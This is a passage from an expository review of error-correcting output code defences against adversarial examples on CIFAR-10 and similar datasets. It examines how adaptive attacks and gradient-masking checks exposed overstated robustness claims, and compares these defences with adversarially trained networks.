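| 16 bits, four per extractor | 4 | 2.1 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 16 bits, all separate | 16 | 8.1 | 1,000 | 40 |
| 64 bits, four per extractor | 16 | 8.6 | 1,000 | 40 |
| 64 bits, all separate | 64 | 32.5 | 1,000 | 160 |

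Networks for separate bits can train in parallel, so with enough hardware the ensemble takes only as long to train as one network, but the total computation stays the same. Adversarial training with two PGD steps per batch increases that computation further, because each network computes three gradients instead of one. The 16-bit ensemble would then need roughly 120 times as much computation as the single softmax network on the same schedule.

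Philippon and Gagné trained their coded ensembles on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs and their softmax baselines for 400, but this doesn't show that coded networks learn more slowly, because the coded ensembles also had lower learning rates. Their rate was 10⁻⁴ for 900 epochs and 10⁻⁵ for the last 100, while the baselines had 10⁻³ throughout. On Fashion-MNIST, coded ensembles trained for 60 epochs at 10⁻⁵ and baselines for 15 at 10⁻⁴. Philippon and Gagné used Adam, an optimiser whose steps are roughly proportional to the learning rate. Summed over all epochs, the CIFAR-10 learning rates come to 0.091 for the coded ensembles and 0.4 for the baselines, so the longer schedule allowed less total movement of the weights.

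Each training schedule was chosen to get the best accuracy and robustness from its architecture, and the two groups of models also used different losses. A controlled comparison would tune each model's learning rate for speed, then record when each model first reached the same accuracy.

### Speed and robustness in the same model

No published study seems to have shown both faster training and better robustness in one model. Yang and colleagues and Rodríguez and colleagues didn't test their networks against adversarial attacks. Chen and colleagues did, but only with weak attacks, and the networks that held up better had trained three times as long. Kim and colleagues measured robustness and clean accuracy, but cited the claims about speed without testing them. Philippon and Gagné's independent bit classifiers withstood adaptive attacks better than ordinary ensembles, but took 2.5 times as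 much compute to train as an equally large softmax ensemble.

Faster training and defence against adversarial examples also call for different code designs. Rodríguez and colleagues used codes with few outputs, all computed by one network, and their most accurate codes gave similar codewords to similar classes. A defence based on error correction needs codewords that are far apart, especially for easily confused classes, and networks that don't all fail on the same inputs.

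## Which reported gains failed under stronger attacks?

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues attacked Verma and Swami's coded ensemble again and reduced its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 57% to under 5%. The accuracy of a similar defence with real-valued target points fell from 24% to under 0.5%. In both cases, almost every photograph had adversarial images close to it that the original attacks had failed to find.

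Tramèr and colleagues tested thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, including both of these. They found all thirteen much weaker than reported, even though nearly all the developers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own.

### Logarithms and saturated bits

The first sign of a problem was in Verma and Swami's own graph, which showed an implausible accuracy of nearly 40% at a perturbation limit of 0.5. Tramèr and colleagues then read the code and found many operations in sequence between the networks' raw outputs and the attacker's loss. The code applies a sigmoid-shaped function such as tanh to the outputs, takes logarithms and applies softmax to get class probabilities, then takes another logarithm in the cross-entropy loss.

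On paper, the first logarithm and the exponential inside softmax cancel. If s_k is the score of class k before the logarithm, then

softmax(log s)_k = s_k / (s_1 + … + s_M)

which is the same normalisation as in the decoder's formula. A computer may not cancel them so cleanly. Tramèr and colleagues compare the defence to a network that ends with log(exp(y)), which should return y. In 32-bit arithmetic, exp(−110) rounds to zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. In a Hadamard decoder, the scores of the wrong classes are often zero to begin with.

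The tanh causes a separate problem, saturation. Its slope at a logit z is 1 − tanh²(z), which shrinks very quickly as z moves away from zero.

| Logit | tanh | Slope of tanh |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.0099 |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 0.00018 |
| 10 | 0.999999996 | 0.000000008 |

A small slope alone doesn't weaken PGD, which uses only the signs of the gradient. But for logits above about 9, tanh rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, and a slope calculated from that value is zero. Saturation also makes the gradient uneven. A bit with a logit of 1 influences it about fifty million times as much as a bit with a logit of 10, so PGD works only on the bits that are already uncertain. With a 32-bit Hadamard code, the attacker has to flip 8 of the 16 bits that differ between two classes. If 9 of the 16 are saturated, PGD can flip only the other 7.

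### From 57% to under 5%

The remedy was to skip these operations. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the logarithm, which leaves a class score that depends directly on the raw logits, and replaced cross-entropy with the margin loss. For a codebook of +1s and −1s, this amounts to lowering

z · C_y − max over k ≠ y of (z · C_k)

where y is the correct class. The gradient with respect to z is now a difference between two codewords, and it stays the same size however large the logits are. With a limit of 0.031, this change alone brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 20%.

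The simplified classifier differs from the real one, but it only has to supply useful gradients, as in the Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation of Athalye and colleagues.

Three routine additions to the attack then reduced accuracy to under 5%. The attack targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, ran five times per class from different random starting points, and counted a success if any of the 100 steps in a run produced an adversarial image, even if the last one didn't. This gave 45 runs and up to 4,500 candidate images for each photograph.

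The 32-bit ensemble had therefore lost more than 37 of its reported 57 percentage points of accuracy before the extra search began. For comparison, the undefended softmax network in Verma and Swami's table was 7.0% accurate under their much weaker attack. Tramèr and colleagues give no result for the 64-bit ensemble, which had scored 60.1%, but it uses the same decoder, so there is little reason to expect it to do better.

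Tramèr and colleagues think some version of the defences based on output codes may help, but that its developers would have to show this with a strong adaptive attack. They contacted the developers of all thirteen defences they had attacked and offered to share code or adversarial examples. Every group acknowledged that the attacks worked, except one that didn't reply.

### A fixed target point for each class

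Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, proposed the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss. It gives each class a fixed point μ in the network's feature space and trains an image's features g to move towards the point for its class y:

L = ½ ‖g − μ_y‖²

The classifier picks the class whose point is nearest. All the points have the same norm (10 in the main experiments), and Pang and colleagues place them to make the smallest angle between any two as large as possible. For ten classes this gives a regular simplex. The method is therefore close to Kim and colleagues' multi-way encoding, but uses simplex codewords instead of random orthogonal ones.

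Pang and colleagues' argument for the simplex has little to do with error correction. With softmax, training can keep lowering the loss by spreading features further out. They wanted each class's features to form a dense cluster instead, on the theory that robust learning needs many training examples close together. They reported faster convergence and better robustness than with softmax. On CIFAR-10, under a 50-step untargeted PGD attack with a limit of 8/255, their network kept 24.8% accuracy and an ordinary softmax network kept 3.6%. Replacing the simplex with random points of equal norm gave 18.4%, so most of the apparent gain didn't depend on the simplex.

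Tramèr and colleagues began with PGD on the cross-entropy loss, using logits calculated from the distances to the points. The largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200. That is about what one would expect if the logits are negative squared distances, since two points of a ten-class simplex with norm 10 lie 14.9 apart, and 14.9 squared is 222. Softmax then rounds the probabilities of the wrong classes to zero, as it did for the cat photograph whose logits were multiplied by 200. Dividing the logits by a large constant lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. Aiming directly at the fixed points worked much better. For each wrong class t, the attack minimised

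‖g − μ_t‖²

which contains no exponential and no logarithm. Accuracy dropped to under 0.5%.

The geometry may explain why choosing a target helps the attack so much. When an image's features lie at the centre of their own class, all nine rival points are equally far away. An untargeted cross-entropy attack then pushes the features away from their own centre without favouring any rival, and they must travel 10 units to reach a tie, compared with 7.5 if they move straight towards one rival.

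Tramèr and colleagues say the original evaluation contained no analysis of adaptive attacks, but Pang and colleagues describe their attacks as adaptive. One of these attacks minimised the squared distance to a target class's point, as the later successful attack did, but left 26.6% accuracy. The loss was therefore already the right one, and the most obvious difference is that the later attack tried all nine targets. The untargeted version used by Pang and colleagues maximised the distance to the correct point, so, like an attack on Kim and colleagues' squared error, it aimed at no particular wrong class.

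### What AutoAttack found

Croce and Hein independently tested two networks trained with this loss. The first had no adversarial training and a reported accuracy of 31.4%.

| Attack | Accuracy without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.52% | 80.89% |
| PGD on cross-entropy | 89.48% | 57.07% |
| Random search without gradients | 35.82% | 49.73% |
| Targeted PGD on the logit ratio | 0.00% | 43.50% |
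| All of AutoAttack | 0.00% | 43.48% |
| Reported by the developers | 31.4% | 55.0% |

PGD on cross-entropy barely touched the first network, yet PGD with another loss broke it completely. The other loss is the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which Croce and Hein designed for logits of unusual size. It divides the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. For the cat photograph, with logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, it comes to

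−(2.0 − 1.0) / (2.0 − 0.1) = −0.53

Multiplying the logits by 200 leaves the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss unchanged, so their scale can no longer make the gradient vanish. AutoAttack's targeted version of the loss uses a slightly different denominator.

With adversarial training, the network was robust, but its accuracy was 11.5 points lower than reported and just below the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' network in the same test. The two networks have different architectures, and the table doesn't include the softmax network that Pang and colleagues trained adversarially as a control, so the results don't show whether the new loss helped slightly or not at all.

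No independent group has tested the 52.4% that Kim and colleagues reported for their multi-way network, so these figures are probably the best available guide to how far it would fall under a stronger attack. Their own attack, with a margin loss and 50 restarts, was stronger than the untargeted attack that produced the 55.0% here, so their figure might fall by less than 11.5 points. A fall of 8.4 points would still erase its lead over Mądry and colleagues' network, which scored 44.04%.

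### Attacking one bit at a time

Most of these results concern untargeted robustness. Zhang and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that targeted attacks on Verma and Swami's ensemble were lacking, and they wanted to know whether an attacker could also choose which wrong label the ensemble gives. They first adapted the Carlini–Wagner attack by replacing each class's logit with the inner product between the tanh outputs and that class's codeword, so the attack has to optimise through the tanh. They also noticed that an attack could change one bit and leave the others almost unchanged, because each bit had been trained separately.

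Their own attack uses the raw logits and skips the decoder. If t_i is the value of bit i in the target codeword, +1 or −1, the attack minimises

‖δ‖ − λ · min( 2t_1 z_1, …, 2t_N z_N, c )

The product t_i z_i is positive when bit i has the sign the attacker wants, and the minimum picks out the bit furthest from that sign. Suppose the target is (+1, +1, −1, −1) and the logits are (3, −2, −1, 4). The products are 3, −2, 1 and −4, so the attack starts by lowering the fourth logit. Once the fourth product rises above −2, the attack switches to the second bit. It stops pushing the logits when every product has reached the threshold c, which was zero in the main tests. A higher c produces more confident errors. A binary search chooses λ, and the algorithm keeps the smallest successful perturbation it finds along the way, so the resulting output needn't match the whole target codeword.

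Zhang and colleagues tested this on 300 images from each of three datasets, with a random target class for each image. They used 16-bit Hadamard codes for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and a 32-bit code for 32 classes of GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. The bits shared the network's first six layers, and each had ten more of its own. The table shows success rates at the strongest settings, with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels in brackets. A higher PSNR means a smaller perturbation.

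| Dataset | Bit-level attack on code | Adapted Carlini–Wagner on code | Carlini–Wagner on one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.6% (38.41) | 92.6% (36.97) | 100% (39.99) |
| GTSRB | 93.3% (38.97) | 42.3% (39.20) | 81.5% (42.51) |
| MNIST | 72.3% (22.35) | 57.6% (20.35) | 78.0% (25.29) |

Even the adapted Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 92.6% of the CIFAR-10 images. In Verma and Swami's tests, the 16-bit ensemble had kept 76% accuracy under the untargeted attack, which should be easier. The two studies used different networks, but they also differed in how long the attack searched. When Zhang and colleagues limited the search to 5 values of λ with 100 iterations each, the adapted attack succeeded on only 53.6% of images and the bit-level attack on 69.3%, while the attack on the one-hot network already succeeded on 92.5%. With 10 values and 2,000 iterations, the gap between the bit-level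 attack on the code and the attack on the one-hot network shrank from 23 points to 1.4. On CIFAR-10, the code made the attack take more computation, which a tester who stopped early would have mistaken for robustness.

A third attack, Layerwise Origin-Target Synthesis (LOTS), moves an image's logits towards those of real images from the target class. It did about as well as the bit-level attack on CIFAR-10 and slightly better on MNIST, but on GTSRB, which used a longer code, it stopped at 42%.

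### How much larger is the perturbation?

Because these attacks have no perturbation limit, what matters is how much the attacker has to change. On CIFAR-10 the gap between the bit-level attack on the code and the attack on the one-hot network is 1.58 decibels. Since PSNR is 20 times a base-10 logarithm, the ratio between the perturbations is

10^(1.58/20) = 1.20

The coded network therefore required a perturbation about 20% larger. The root mean square change over all colour values was about 3.1 of the 255 steps, compared with 2.6 for one-hot encoding. This small gain happens to equal the advantage that the earlier geometric estimate gives for a 16-bit Hadamard code when the logits' gradients have a similarity of 0.5, and is well below the factor of two for independent bits.

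The gap looks larger on the other datasets, about 50% on GTSRB and 40% on MNIST, but those comparisons are harder to trust. PSNR is averaged over successful attacks only. On GTSRB, the attack succeeded on 93.3% of images against the code and 81.5% against the one-hot network, so the code's average probably includes more of the difficult images, which need larger perturbations. The one-hot success rates are also all multiples of 0.5%, which would fit a sample of 200 images rather than 300, so the two columns may not use the same images.

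On MNIST, neither attack was close to converging. With 10 values of λ and 100 iterations, the bit-level attack on the coded network succeeded on 29.3% of images and the attack on the one-hot network on 1.5%, which would suggest that the code made the network less robust. By 1,000 iterations, the attack on the one-hot network succeeded more often. Because the ranking depends on when the attacks stop, these results can't show which network is more robust.

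A better attack, JMA, later succeeded on some of the images where earlier attempts had failed. It uses the Jacobian to find the smallest change that moves an image into the target class's region. Tondi and colleagues tested JMA on 200 images per dataset and reran the bit-level attack for comparison. Each cell gives the success rate, the typical change in steps of 1/255 (calculated from the reported mean squared error) and the average time per image.

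| Coded network | JMA | Bit-level attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100%, 2.7 steps, 3 seconds | 99%, 3.5 steps, 36 minutes |
| GTSRB | 98%, 3.1 steps, 9 seconds | 93%, 3.5 steps, 39 minutes |
| MNIST | 100%, 19 steps, 46 seconds | 73%, 20 steps, 46 minutes |

The roughly one-quarter of MNIST images that had survived the bit-level attack were therefore vulnerable too. On CIFAR-10, JMA reduced the typical change by about 24%, more than the code's apparent advantage over one-hot encoding. The advantage may still be real, since Tondi and colleagues report no attack on a one-hot CIFAR-10 network, and a better attack might have reduced the typical change for that network too.

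On GTSRB, JMA succeeded on 98% of images against the coded network, in 3.1 steps. At the same settings, it succeeded on only 88% against a one-hot network and needed 3.7 steps, so the coded network was easier to attack with JMA. Carlini–Wagner needed only 2.3 steps against one-hot encoding, but it succeeded on 82% of images even after half an hour on each. Neither attack was best on both success rate and number of steps, so the GTSRB results don't establish an advantage for either encoding.

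### Checks that would have exposed the failures

Like Verma and Swami's graph, Pang and colleagues' table contained warning signs. Doubling the perturbation limit from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy under untargeted PGD only from 24.8% to 17.5%. At the larger limit, accuracy was 13.4% under PGD with a single target. The targeted attack did more damage even though its task is harder, since every image that reaches the chosen class also counts as an untargeted success. The untargeted loss must therefore have been guiding the attack badly.

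Comparing losses would have been just as revealing, and Carlini and Wagner had published the margin loss in 2016. Counting the zeros in the gradient is another simple check. On one CIFAR-10 network, Croce and Hein found that the cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and that dividing the logits by a constant made PGD much more effective.

Gradient-free attacks are less dependable as a check. Pang and colleagues ran one that estimates the gradient from random samples. When they increased the number of samples from 128 to 8,192, accuracy fell from 57% to 37%, towards the accuracy under untargeted PGD. They took this as evidence against gradient masking, but more samples only give a better estimate of the gradient of the same loss. If that gradient doesn't lead towards misclassification, both attacks will fail.

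Philippon and Gagné later relied on the same kind of accuracy curve as Verma and Swami. Their coded ensembles had near-zero accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.08, but they claim robustness at 0.031, less than half that limit.

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) proposed a more direct test of the attack: plant an adversarial example and see whether the attack finds it. They sample some points very close to a test image and others at the perturbation limit, then keep the network's feature layers and train a new final layer to separate the two groups. If it separates them perfectly, every sampled point at the limit is an adversarial example for the new classifier. The tester then runs the original attack on this classifier, along with a random search to see how hard the task is. If the attack misses these known examples,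 its failure to find any in the original network doesn't show that none exist. Eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

Coded networks would need a modified version of this test. The standard version fits a plain linear layer, which would remove the tanh and the logarithms that made Verma and Swami's ensemble hard to attack. A weak attack could then pass the test and still fail on the real network. Zimmermann and colleagues say that the new layer should use the same kind of mechanism as the original, which for a coded network means keeping the codewords and the whole decoder. They also rescale the new layer's weights so that its logits cover the original range, which would matter for a network whose logits run from 0 to −200.

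*Ensemble everything everywhere*, a later defence that combines several predictions and adds randomness, failed in the same way. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 62% at a perturbation limit of 8/255. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* attributed much of this to gradient masking and reduced the accuracy to 11%. An earlier version of that re-evaluation had to be corrected because a bug produced perturbations ten times larger than the limit. Attack results therefore need checking too, starting with the size of the perturbations in the final images.

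## Do independently trained bits and adversarial training make codes robust?

An error-correcting code can protect a label only if no single perturbation flips many bits. After Tramèr and colleagues broke Verma and Swami's ensemble, in which groups of bits shared a network, two teams tried to make the bits fail separately. Yang Song, Qiyu Kang and Wee Peng Tay, in *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks*, shared most layers between bits and relied on the codebook and the training loss to make the bits differ. They reported 59.6% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, and 69.4% with adversarial training, but their attacks were weak. Philippon and Gagné gave every bit its own network, attacked the full model more carefully, and reported 26.4% accuracy without adversarial training and 44.2% with it. The best adversarially trained networks with ordinary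 outputs now keep about 74% accuracy under attack.

### How much could independent bits help?

By the earlier geometric estimate, the perturbation an attacker needs grows with the square root of the number of bits they must change if the bits are independent, but doesn't grow at all if the bits respond to the image in the same way. A 64-bit code has four times the codeword distance of a 16-bit one, so with independent bits it should withstand a perturbation about twice as large.

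Separate weights don't guarantee independence, because adversarial images often transfer between separately trained networks. These images may transfer less when each network learns a different way of dividing the classes.

### A codebook and a loss designed for diversity

Song and colleagues call their design an error-correcting neural network, or ECNN. To measure how differently two columns of a codebook divide the classes, they use the variation of information,

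VI(a, b) = H(a) + H(b) − 2 I(a, b)

where H is the entropy of one division of the classes and I is the information that one division gives about the other. Two identical columns score 0. So do a column and its complement, although they differ in every position, because they set the same task. For ten classes, two five-and-five splits that overlap as evenly as possible score 1.94 bits.

To check that this matters, they kept 15 columns of their 30-bit codebook and replaced the other 15 with the complements of those they kept. Accuracy under PGD fell from 71.6% to 31.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 85.1% to 84.0%.

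The network is a ResNet-20, which has nine residual blocks. All 30 bits share the first eight blocks, and each bit has its own ninth block and a small layer of 32 features. A shared final layer turns each bit's features into a logit. Song and colleagues share this layer because, with separate final layers, two bits could have the same features in a different order, and an attack on one bit would carry over to the other. The whole network has 490,497 parameters, about a fifth as many as Verma and Swami's 16-bit ensemble.

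The diversity term in the loss began as a comparison between bits. Training was supposed to make the features for one bit useless to another bit's final layer, by maximising the entropy of the prediction that this layer would make from them. But once every bit has the same final layer, the comparison disappears, and the loss for each bit becomes

ℓ(z, correct bit) − γ · H(p)

where z is the bit's logit, p is the probability it gives for the bit and H(p) is the entropy of that prediction. The term now just penalises confidence. Song and colleagues point out that, with cross-entropy, it amounts to label smoothing, a common technique that replaces hard 0 and 1 targets with softer ones. Any diversity between bits therefore has to come from the codebook and from the layers that they don't share. In a ten-bit network, removing the term reduced accuracy under PGD from 41.2% to 17.0%. They attribute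 this to lost diversity, but the change in confidence could also explain it.

### Were the attacks on ECNN adaptive?

The attacks were partly adaptive. Song and colleagues followed two recommendations from Tramèr and colleagues by leaving out the logarithm and using a margin loss for PGD, but they kept the tanh between the logits and the loss. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, with a PGD perturbation limit of 0.04. JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, changes one pixel at a time.

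| Attack | Verma and Swami, 16 bits | ECNN, 30 bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 85.1% |
| PGD | 63.1% | 71.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 68.0% | 80.8% |
| Blind-spot | 61.3% | 78.7% |
| JSMA | 68.2% | 84.2% |

The middle column shows that the attack was weak. PGD left a defence of this kind with 63.1% accuracy, although Verma and Swami's own PGD had already cut their 16-bit ensemble to 51.5% at the smaller limit of 0.031, and Tramèr and colleagues had cut the 32-bit version to below 5%. The 71.6% for ECNN is therefore little evidence that it is robust.

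Saturation of the tanh may be part of the reason. If each bit trains with cross-entropy, the loss above is lowest where 1/p = γz. With γ = 0.1, the logit there is about 10, enough to saturate the tanh. But saturation can't explain everything, because training without the confidence penalty would push the logits higher still, yet the ten-bit network without the penalty was easier to attack.

A second table in the paper conflicts with the first. It gives 59.6% accuracy for the same 30-bit design under a 200-step PGD attack at 0.03. Any perturbation allowed at 0.03 is also allowed at 0.04, so if both figures describe the same trained network, its accuracy at 0.04 can't be above 59.6%.

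The supplement contains two attacks meant to be more adaptive, on a version of ECNN trained with a hinge loss. PGD on the raw logits reduced accuracy from 85.0% to 79.1% at 0.04. A Carlini–Wagner attack that Zhang and colleagues had adapted for coded networks left 81.5%. The settings listed for that attack include no perturbation limit, so such high accuracy suggests that the attack wasn't working properly. Song and colleagues suspected that the parameters or losses of these attacks were "not optimized", and left more effective attacks to future work.

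Their transfer test doesn't have this problem, because it uses no gradients from the target network. Another group had made 392 adversarial images of German traffic signs using a different network. ECNN classified 79.6% of them correctly, and an ordinary ResNet-20 classified 48.2% correctly. The difference is real, but the attacker knew neither the codebook nor the architecture.

When Song and colleagues gave each bit an entirely separate network, accuracy under PGD dropped from 71.6% to 51.1% and clean accuracy from 85.1% to 79.2%. They attributed this to overfitting in a model with 8.2 million parameters. Philippon and Gagné, by contrast, found that separate networks improved robustness. The lower clean accuracy suggests that Song and colleagues' separate version hadn't trained well, and their PGD attack was too weak to rank the two versions reliably. Their results look just as erratic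 across code lengths, with the 15-, 20- and 25-bit networks all scoring between 48% and 51% and the 30-bit network scoring 71.6%.

### One network per bit

Philippon and Gagné returned to Dietterich and Bakiri's arrangement, in which a separate classifier learns each bit. As far as they knew, nobody had tested it against adversarial images. They trained each network with a hinge loss on its own bit. Their decoder, like Verma and Swami's, scores each class by the inner product of the tanh outputs and the codeword, but it leaves out the logarithm and the step that sets negative scores to zero. For comparison, Philippon and Gagné built versions in which two or four bits share a feature extractor.

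Their versions of PGD use various combinations of three changes from Tramèr and colleagues: using the margin loss, removing the tanh, and keeping a successful image even if later steps undo the success. The table gives each model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity attack that worked best against it, with a perturbation limit of 0.031.

| Code length | Four bits per extractor | Two bits per extractor | Separate networks |
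|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1.4% | 7.1% | 26.4% |
| 32 bits | 3.3% | 11.7% | 25.0% |
| 64 bits | 5.6% | 12.0% | 23.6% |

The accuracy of ordinary ensembles of 6 and 16 softmax networks fell to about zero. The larger ensemble has almost the same number of parameters as the 16 separate bit networks, so size doesn't explain the difference. But the coded ensemble was less accurate on clean images, at 85.8% compared with 90.9%.

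The softmax ensembles also differed in loss and learning rate, either of which can affect how hard a network is to attack. The coded ensembles with shared layers used the same hinge loss and learning rates as the separate ones but did far worse. The comparison within each row is therefore better evidence that separation helps than the comparison with softmax ensembles.

Three of the ensembles in the table have 16 extractors but differ in how many bits use each one. Accuracy is 26.4% with 16 bits (a separate network for each), 11.7% with 32 bits (two per extractor) and 5.6% with 64 bits (four per extractor). Adding bits without adding extractors made the ensemble easier to fool, even though it increased the distance between codewords.

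Longer codes didn't make ensembles of separate networks more robust either. If the bits were independent, the 64-bit ensemble should have been clearly more robust than the 16-bit one, but its accuracy was slightly lower. Under the strongest Carlini–Wagner attack, with an L2 limit of 1.0, accuracy fell from 27.0% to 16.3%. Bits from separate networks are evidently still far from independent. Philippon and Gagné suggest that longer codebooks contain more similar columns, so more of the networks learn nearly the same task.

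On Fashion-MNIST, separation mattered less. With 32-bit codes and a limit of 0.06, accuracy was 20.9% with four bits per extractor, 26.8% with two and 28.5% with separate networks, compared with 5.7% for an ordinary ensemble of six. Philippon and Gagné think that more complex images allow the networks to learn more varied features, but they didn't test this.

### Which change to the attack mattered?

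The change to the attack that reduced accuracy most depended on the model. For 16 separate networks, keeping successful images reduced accuracy from 41.1% to 26.4%, and neither the margin loss nor removing the tanh reduced it further. For the 64-bit code with four bits per extractor, switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss reduced accuracy from 31.3% to 5.6% when the attack kept successful images.

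Code length probably explains this. When the outputs match the correct class's 64-bit codeword and another class's codeword differs from it in 32 positions, the correct class's score is 64 higher than the other's, and the cross-entropy gradient nearly vanishes. With 16 bits the difference is only 16, which leaves a usable gradient.

Removing the tanh while keeping cross-entropy weakened the attack, and accuracy on the same 64-bit ensemble rose to 45.4%. Raw outputs can be much larger than 1, so without the tanh the scores can be even further apart when they reach the softmax. Removing one source of gradient masking can therefore make another worse. Testing only this combination would have greatly overstated the model's robust accuracy, which is at most 5.6%.

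### How many bits does an attack flip?

To measure diversity, Philippon and Gagné counted how many bits were wrong after each attack. An attacker has to flip at least 4 bits of the 16-bit code to fool the decoder, and 8 to reach the nearest wrong codeword exactly. When four bits shared an extractor, the counts peaked at the full distance between codewords, so successful attacks usually changed the output to another class's codeword. With 16 separate networks, the counts were spread out and had a small peak near 4 but none at 8. The separate 32-bit and 64-bit ensembles fell in between.

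This fits the idea that separate networks are harder to fool together, but an attack that works badly will also flip few bits. Attacking one bit at a time and recording how many others flip would be a more direct test. Song and colleagues did something similar with a ten-bit ECNN, testing adversarial images made against one binary classifier on the others. They reported low transfer, but they showed results for only the first four classifiers and used PGD on networks that may have had poor gradients.

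### How reliable is the 26.4%?

Philippon and Gagné attacked 2,000 random test images, so the standard error from sampling is only about 1 percentage point. But they report a single figure for each design, so the variation between training runs or random codebooks is unknown.

The strength of the attack is more of a concern. PGD ran for 200 steps, each a third of the perturbation limit, so three steps in one direction move a pixel from its original value to the limit. On about 15% of the images, the attack found an adversarial example and then moved away from it, which explains the gap between 41.1% and 26.4%. For the ordinary ensembles, keeping the adversarial examples it found changed the result by only about 0.1 points. If PGD often steps out of adversarial regions on the coded ensemble, it may well step over others without landing in them. An obvious next test is to use smaller steps,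 or automatically adjusted ones as in AutoAttack.

All the attacks were untargeted. The paper describes no random restarts, no separate attacks targeting each of the nine wrong classes, no AutoAttack and no gradient-free attack. These omissions could matter a lot, because targeted attacks and restarts helped Tramèr and colleagues reduce the accuracy of Verma and Swami's ensemble to below 5%.

They also report the result of the strongest single attack rather than the combined result. Accuracy was 26.4% under cross-entropy PGD and 26.6% under margin-loss PGD, but the two attacks may have failed on different images. Counting only the images classified correctly under every attack, as AutoAttack does, could only lower the figure and would have required no new attacks.

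So 26.4% is an upper limit, and it will probably fall. AutoAttack had lowered the reported accuracy of almost all the defences in a large study, according to *RobustBench*, the 2020 paper by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues that introduced the leaderboard. Philippon and Gagné released their experiment as a preprint with public code, but no independent group seems to have repeated it. Even so, their ensemble withstood adaptive attacks that reduced the accuracy of ordinary ensembles to about zero. A stronger attack is needed to tell whether adversarial images are rarer around its test images or only harder for PGD to find.

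### Adding adversarial training

Song and colleagues adversarially trained ECNN on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. They generated the adversarial images with 50 steps of PGD against the whole network, and tested with 200 steps at a perturbation limit of 0.03.

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 10.9% | 51.9% |
| ECNN, 30 bits | 59.6% | 69.4% |

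The paper claims a gain of about 18 points over adversarial training alone, from 51.9% to 69.4%. But its attack did not fully break even an ordinary ResNet-20, which kept 10.9% accuracy, whereas the softmax networks that Philippon and Gagné attacked with PGD at a similar limit kept less than 1%. The 69.4% is also implausible for its time, especially for ECNN, which has fewer than half a million parameters. In late 2020, the best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, a much larger network trained with extra data, had 65.87%, and the best without extra data had 57.14%.

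Adversarial training may have made the problem worse. The training attack used cross-entropy on the decoder's output, after the tanh. If the gradients of that loss were poor, the network was training on images that weren't especially adversarial for it, and it could lower its loss by making its gradients less useful to the attack instead of becoming more robust.

Philippon and Gagné objected to the method for another reason. An image that fools a 16-bit ensemble needs to flip only 4 bits, so the other 12 networks may train on a perturbation that does little to them. They instead attack each network separately, using the hinge loss on its single output, and train it on the resulting adversarial images. They compared the two methods on the ensemble of 16 separate networks. Robust accuracy below is the lower result from two PGD attacks at 0.031, one with cross-entropy and one with the margin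 loss. Both attacks keep successful images.

| Training images | PGD steps in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 85.8% | 26.4% |
| Attacks on each bit | 2 | 80.7% | 41.6% |
| Attacks on each bit | 5 | 75.2% | 44.2% |
| Attacks on the ensemble | 2 | 80.5% | 34.2% |
| Attacks on the ensemble | 5 | 78.2% | 36.4% |
| Attacks on the ensemble | 10 | 77.5% | 34.8% |

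At two steps, the methods have nearly the same clean accuracy, but training on each bit's own attacks is 7.4 points more robust. Ensemble-level training didn't improve with ten steps, so a lack of steps doesn't explain why it did worse. This comparison is the closest to an outside check on Song and colleagues' adversarial training, although the architecture is different. Training on perturbations against the whole ensemble gave about 35% robust accuracy here, half of what they reported.

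Increasing per-bit attacks from two steps to five raised robust accuracy by 2.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 5.5 points. Each step is a third of the perturbation limit, so two steps from the original image can reach only two thirds of it. The two-step attacks were probably fairly mild, which would explain why clean accuracy was higher with them.

Philippon and Gagné showed that adversarial training makes a coded ensemble more robust. However, they did not adversarially train a one-hot network or an ordinary ensemble for comparison, so their results don't show whether using a code improves on adversarial training alone.

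### Comparison with current robust models

Results for other networks can partly fill that gap. A ResNet-18 on the 2020 leaderboard, trained with a fast form of adversarial training and no extra data, had 83.34% clean accuracy and 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 46.95% accuracy under AutoAttack for a single PreActResNet-18, a ResNet-18 variant, after ordinary adversarial training with ten PGD steps. The coded ensemble's 44.2% comes from a weaker test, and its clean accuracy is 8 points lower than the first ResNet-18's.

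*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) averaged results across the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from 2018 to 2024 in RobustBench's L-infinity ranking. In April 2026, the top model on RobustBench was a WideResNet-94-16 from 2024, a very large network trained with 300 million extra synthetic images.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 separate bits | 85.8% | 26.4% | PGD variants |
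| 16 separate bits, adversarial training | 75.2% | 44.2% | PGD variants |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 83.3% | 43.2% | AutoAttack |
| Average of 98 robust models | 87.5% | 53.4% | AutoAttack |
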